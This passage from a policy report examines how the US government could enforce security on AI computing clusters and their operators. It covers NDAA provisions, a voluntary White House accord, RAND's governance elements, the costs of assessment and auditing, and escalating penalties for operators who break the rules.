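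Section 1512 of the act requires a policy on securing the AI that the department itself uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1533 calls for a framework for assessing models, with testing procedures and security requirements, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025).

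Section 1513 sets no deadline for its framework. The Secretary only had to give Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) points out, and the act does not require anyone to publish that report. The law firm compares the section to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security. CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and reached its final form in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, contractors would not face the finished rules until about the end of 2031.

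Congress may add to section 1513 before then. A House subcommittee's text for the next defence act would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models quickly, neither of which would replace the section (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The House bill would also limit some procurement clauses for commercial products (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), which could make it harder to attach security terms to rented computing. Congress had not agreed on the act by 17 November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

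A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, is closer to a successor. It would apply to suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that had either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. When bidding, they would have to report how they vet staff and protect model weights, then certify the information again every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

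None of this would apply to most public AI computing. Section 1513 does not cover an NSF-funded university cluster or a private data centre on Energy Department land unless it handles AI for the Pentagon.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies to companies whether or not they sell to the Pentagon. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The President called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment, while a contractor could lose its contract for breaking a clause written under section 1513.

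One advantage of the accord is that the companies could start work the next day. An agency could also make part of the accord binding. If one of the six companies wanted to lease a federal site, the lease could require the company to keep the auditor it had promised and to give the Energy Department the auditor's full report.

### RAND's four elements

An agreement with excellent terms can still fail if nobody checks compliance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. It concluded that a regime needs four elements and works less well when any of them is weak.

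The first is leadership with enough legal authority, money and expertise. The health department, for example, at one point lacked the capacity to enforce health privacy rules. It had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or one for about every 17,000.

Agreements also need clear security requirements. These can prescribe measures, as SP 800-171 does, or outcomes, as Britain's framework does. Prescribed measures are easier to check, but they can reduce security to form-filling. Small organisations may not have the staff to work out how to achieve outcomes. An agreement for a research cluster could prescribe rules for logins and patching, but specify only the outcome for separating users' jobs.

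The other two elements are verification and enforcement. Mitch and colleagues found that organisations are less likely to comply fully without independent checks, and that regimes mostly use penalties to get problems fixed. Legal authority to enforce rules can also lapse. The agency responsible for the chemical security programme has been unable to enforce the programme's rules since Congress let the underlying law expire in 2023.

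NAIRR falls short on all four elements because its operations centre has little authority over the machines and no detailed security requirements to check or enforce. At Paducah, the government has the authority of a landowner, but the other three depend on the lease.

Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the organisations in each regime were, so they couldn't establish which approach protects best. Their four elements are a sensible but untested checklist.

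### Four models, two kinds of operator

The study also outlines four ways to govern the security of AI developers. None was designed for shared public computing, so each is worth trying on both a university centre and a commercial operator.

| Model | University computing centre | Commercial operator |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a federal regulator, with audits, fines and suspensions | Light duties for most projects, but the tiers miss small dangerous ones | Strong if it develops frontier models; unclear if it only rents out machines |
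| Authorisation for federal use, an extension of FedRAMP | Little effect unless agencies use models developed there | Strong if federal sales matter to it |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Useful if fees suit a small budget and the rules suit research | Practical, but a company can leave |
| Voluntary cooperation on standards, threat information and testing | Free expert help, with no duty to act on it | It can take the help it likes and skip the rest |

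The regulator in the first model would sort developers by training compute. Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against foreign states and accept government attack tests. Those using between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have yearly audits, and those using less than 10²³ would register their models, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. Mitch and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration.

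The virology team's fine-tuning run from the earlier sections takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, so the team would certify its own compliance. A university that trained a harmless language model on 512 accelerators for 21 days could use up to 9 × 10²³ operations and face yearly audits. A public programme would do better to assign tiers based on compute and the capability and data triggers discussed earlier.

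Fines also affect the two operators differently. In the example penalties, the fine for a critical violation starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue would reach its $1 billion limit after 198 further days, while a university with $1 billion in revenue would reach its $20 million limit after two. The university would have to take that money from teaching and research, so withholding part of its computing award is a better penalty.

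The four models place duties mainly on the model's developer, but on a shared cluster the developer may be a doctoral student who controls neither the firmware nor the logs. The resource provider should be responsible for the machines, and the project should be responsible for its data, its code and honest declarations about the model. A company that rents accelerators to AI developers needs the same division of responsibility in its lease.

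### Self-attestation, outside assessment and monitoring

An operator can declare that it meets a standard, pay an independent assessor to check, or send evidence continuously from its systems.

Self-attestation is the cheapest and quickest way to check compliance, but it has the worst record. When the health department began to audit hospitals and other organisations that had assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019, auditors similarly found that Pentagon contractors were not consistently carrying out required controls and that some hadn't set up multi-factor login. The Pentagon's CMMC programme now requires outside assessments for many contracts.

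A false declaration can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million in 2024 to settle allegations about its cybersecurity on defence and space contracts, and Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 in 2025. Neither settlement involved a finding of liability. Exaggerated claims about an AI system can lead to similar cases, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026). The risk of such cases gives university officials good reason to check that a declaration is accurate before signing it, but a lawsuit years later would not recover stolen model weights.

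Outside assessment is more reliable but costs more. For a small organisation, the Pentagon estimated that assessment at CMMC's middle level would cost about $37,000 over three years if done internally and $105,000 if done by an outside assessor. Neither figure includes putting the controls in place. The difference is about $22,500 a year, which is close to the figure given earlier for larger centres but heavy for a college that lends a few accelerators to a public programme.

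FedRAMP, the federal scheme for cloud services, shows the risk of letting outside assessment grow too slowly. Congress's auditors reported in January 2024 that estimates of the cost of an authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. FedRAMP had trouble keeping up with applications, and Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies responded by using services without authorisation. If a demanding check drives users to unchecked services, it can leave them worse off than a modest check that works. In 2025 FedRAMP began to replace some of its paperwork with automated evidence through its 20x programme.

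An assessment also describes a single moment. If a control fails at a random time and nobody notices before the next check, the average delay is

D = T / 2

where T is the time between checks. A fault would go unnoticed for 18 months on average under a three-year certificate, and for half a day under a daily automatic check. Automation suits facts that a machine can measure, such as firmware versions, closed accounts and missing patches. It can't establish whether a second person really read a request before approving it. The tools can be wrong too. Mitch and colleagues describe research in which some scanners for the payment card industry missed known flaws, so that businesses with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

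A public programme should therefore combine the methods. The operator of a cluster that runs only open coursework could self-certify and accept occasional random checks. A cluster that holds patient records should pass an outside assessment before the data arrives. If a cluster holds restricted model weights, its operator should also send daily evidence, including firmware attestation results.

If NAIRR had 20 clusters and assessed them all at the $117,768 estimate for larger organisations, it would spend about $785,000 a year, or 11% of the operations centre's average budget. If it assessed only the five with the most sensitive work, it would spend under 3%.

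### Too few assessors, and who pays them

In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 organisations would eventually need an outside CMMC assessment at the middle level. Each certificate lasts three years, so assessors would have to complete about 25,500 assessments a year. If 100 firms shared the work equally, each would have to complete one every working day.

Assessors also need to understand AI clusters. One who has mostly seen office networks may fail a cluster for leaving the links between accelerators unencrypted, even though NIST's overlay permits a private network instead, and may not think to ask who can read the checkpoints. A programme could train a small group of specialists and let staff from one national laboratory or university centre assess another. This would be fairly cheap, but two centres that assess each other may both be lenient, so the programme should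 rotate the pairs and send an outsider with each team.

Assessors whom the operator chooses and pays have the same conflict of interest as hired model testers. CMMC bars assessors from judging an organisation they helped prepare within the past three years, which removes the worst cases but still lets the client choose its assessor. A programme could instead collect a fee from every operator, keep a list of approved assessors and assign them itself. Operators could then no longer shop for a lower price or an easier review.

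Mitch and colleagues found that good auditors often advise as well as judge, and small centres need that advice. The programme can still provide it by having one person help a college prepare for the audit and another decide whether it passes.

### Penalties an agency can use

Ending an agreement is the most severe sanction available, but it is often the one operators are least likely to believe an agency will use. Suppose one laboratory runs the only secure enclave that can handle a programme's medical projects. Its managers know that dozens of hospital teams would lose their work if the agency expelled the laboratory for late patches.

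The expected cost of breaking a rule is roughly

E = d × u × L

where d is the chance that the agency detects the violation, u the chance that it then uses the penalty, and L the loss to the operator. Say an operator can save $2 million by skipping a control, and the agency would detect this half the time. If the penalty is the loss of a $100 million contract but the agency would dare to use it only once in 100 cases, the expected cost is $500,000, and skipping the control pays. If the penalty is $5 million and the agency would apply it nine times in ten, the expected cost is $2.25 million, and it doesn't.

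The agreement should therefore set out escalating steps. The operator first gets a written notice and a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a serious flaw and 90 for a moderate one, as in Mitch and colleagues' example. If the operator misses the deadline, the agency withholds part of the payment and sends no new projects. The agency then moves restricted data and model weights elsewhere while ordinary work continues. It terminates the agreement only for fraud or repeated refusal. These steps should not delay an emergency stop when weights are leaving the facility.

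These steps are more believable if the agency can move its work to another centre. It could pay a second centre to keep a small enclave ready and require every provider to help with a move. GSA's new clause covers exit planning and requires terms on moving and deleting data. The time limit for a move has to be realistic, because copying 20 petabytes of files over a dedicated link of 100 gigabits a second would take about 18 days.

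Paducah is the hardest case, because the government can't easily replace a $100 billion tenant and would gain little from an empty campus. Remedies short of ending the lease would be more useful there. The lease could let the Energy Department send in its own assessor at the tenant's expense, charge the tenant daily for unfixed problems, and bar the most sensitive models from the site until those problems are fixed.
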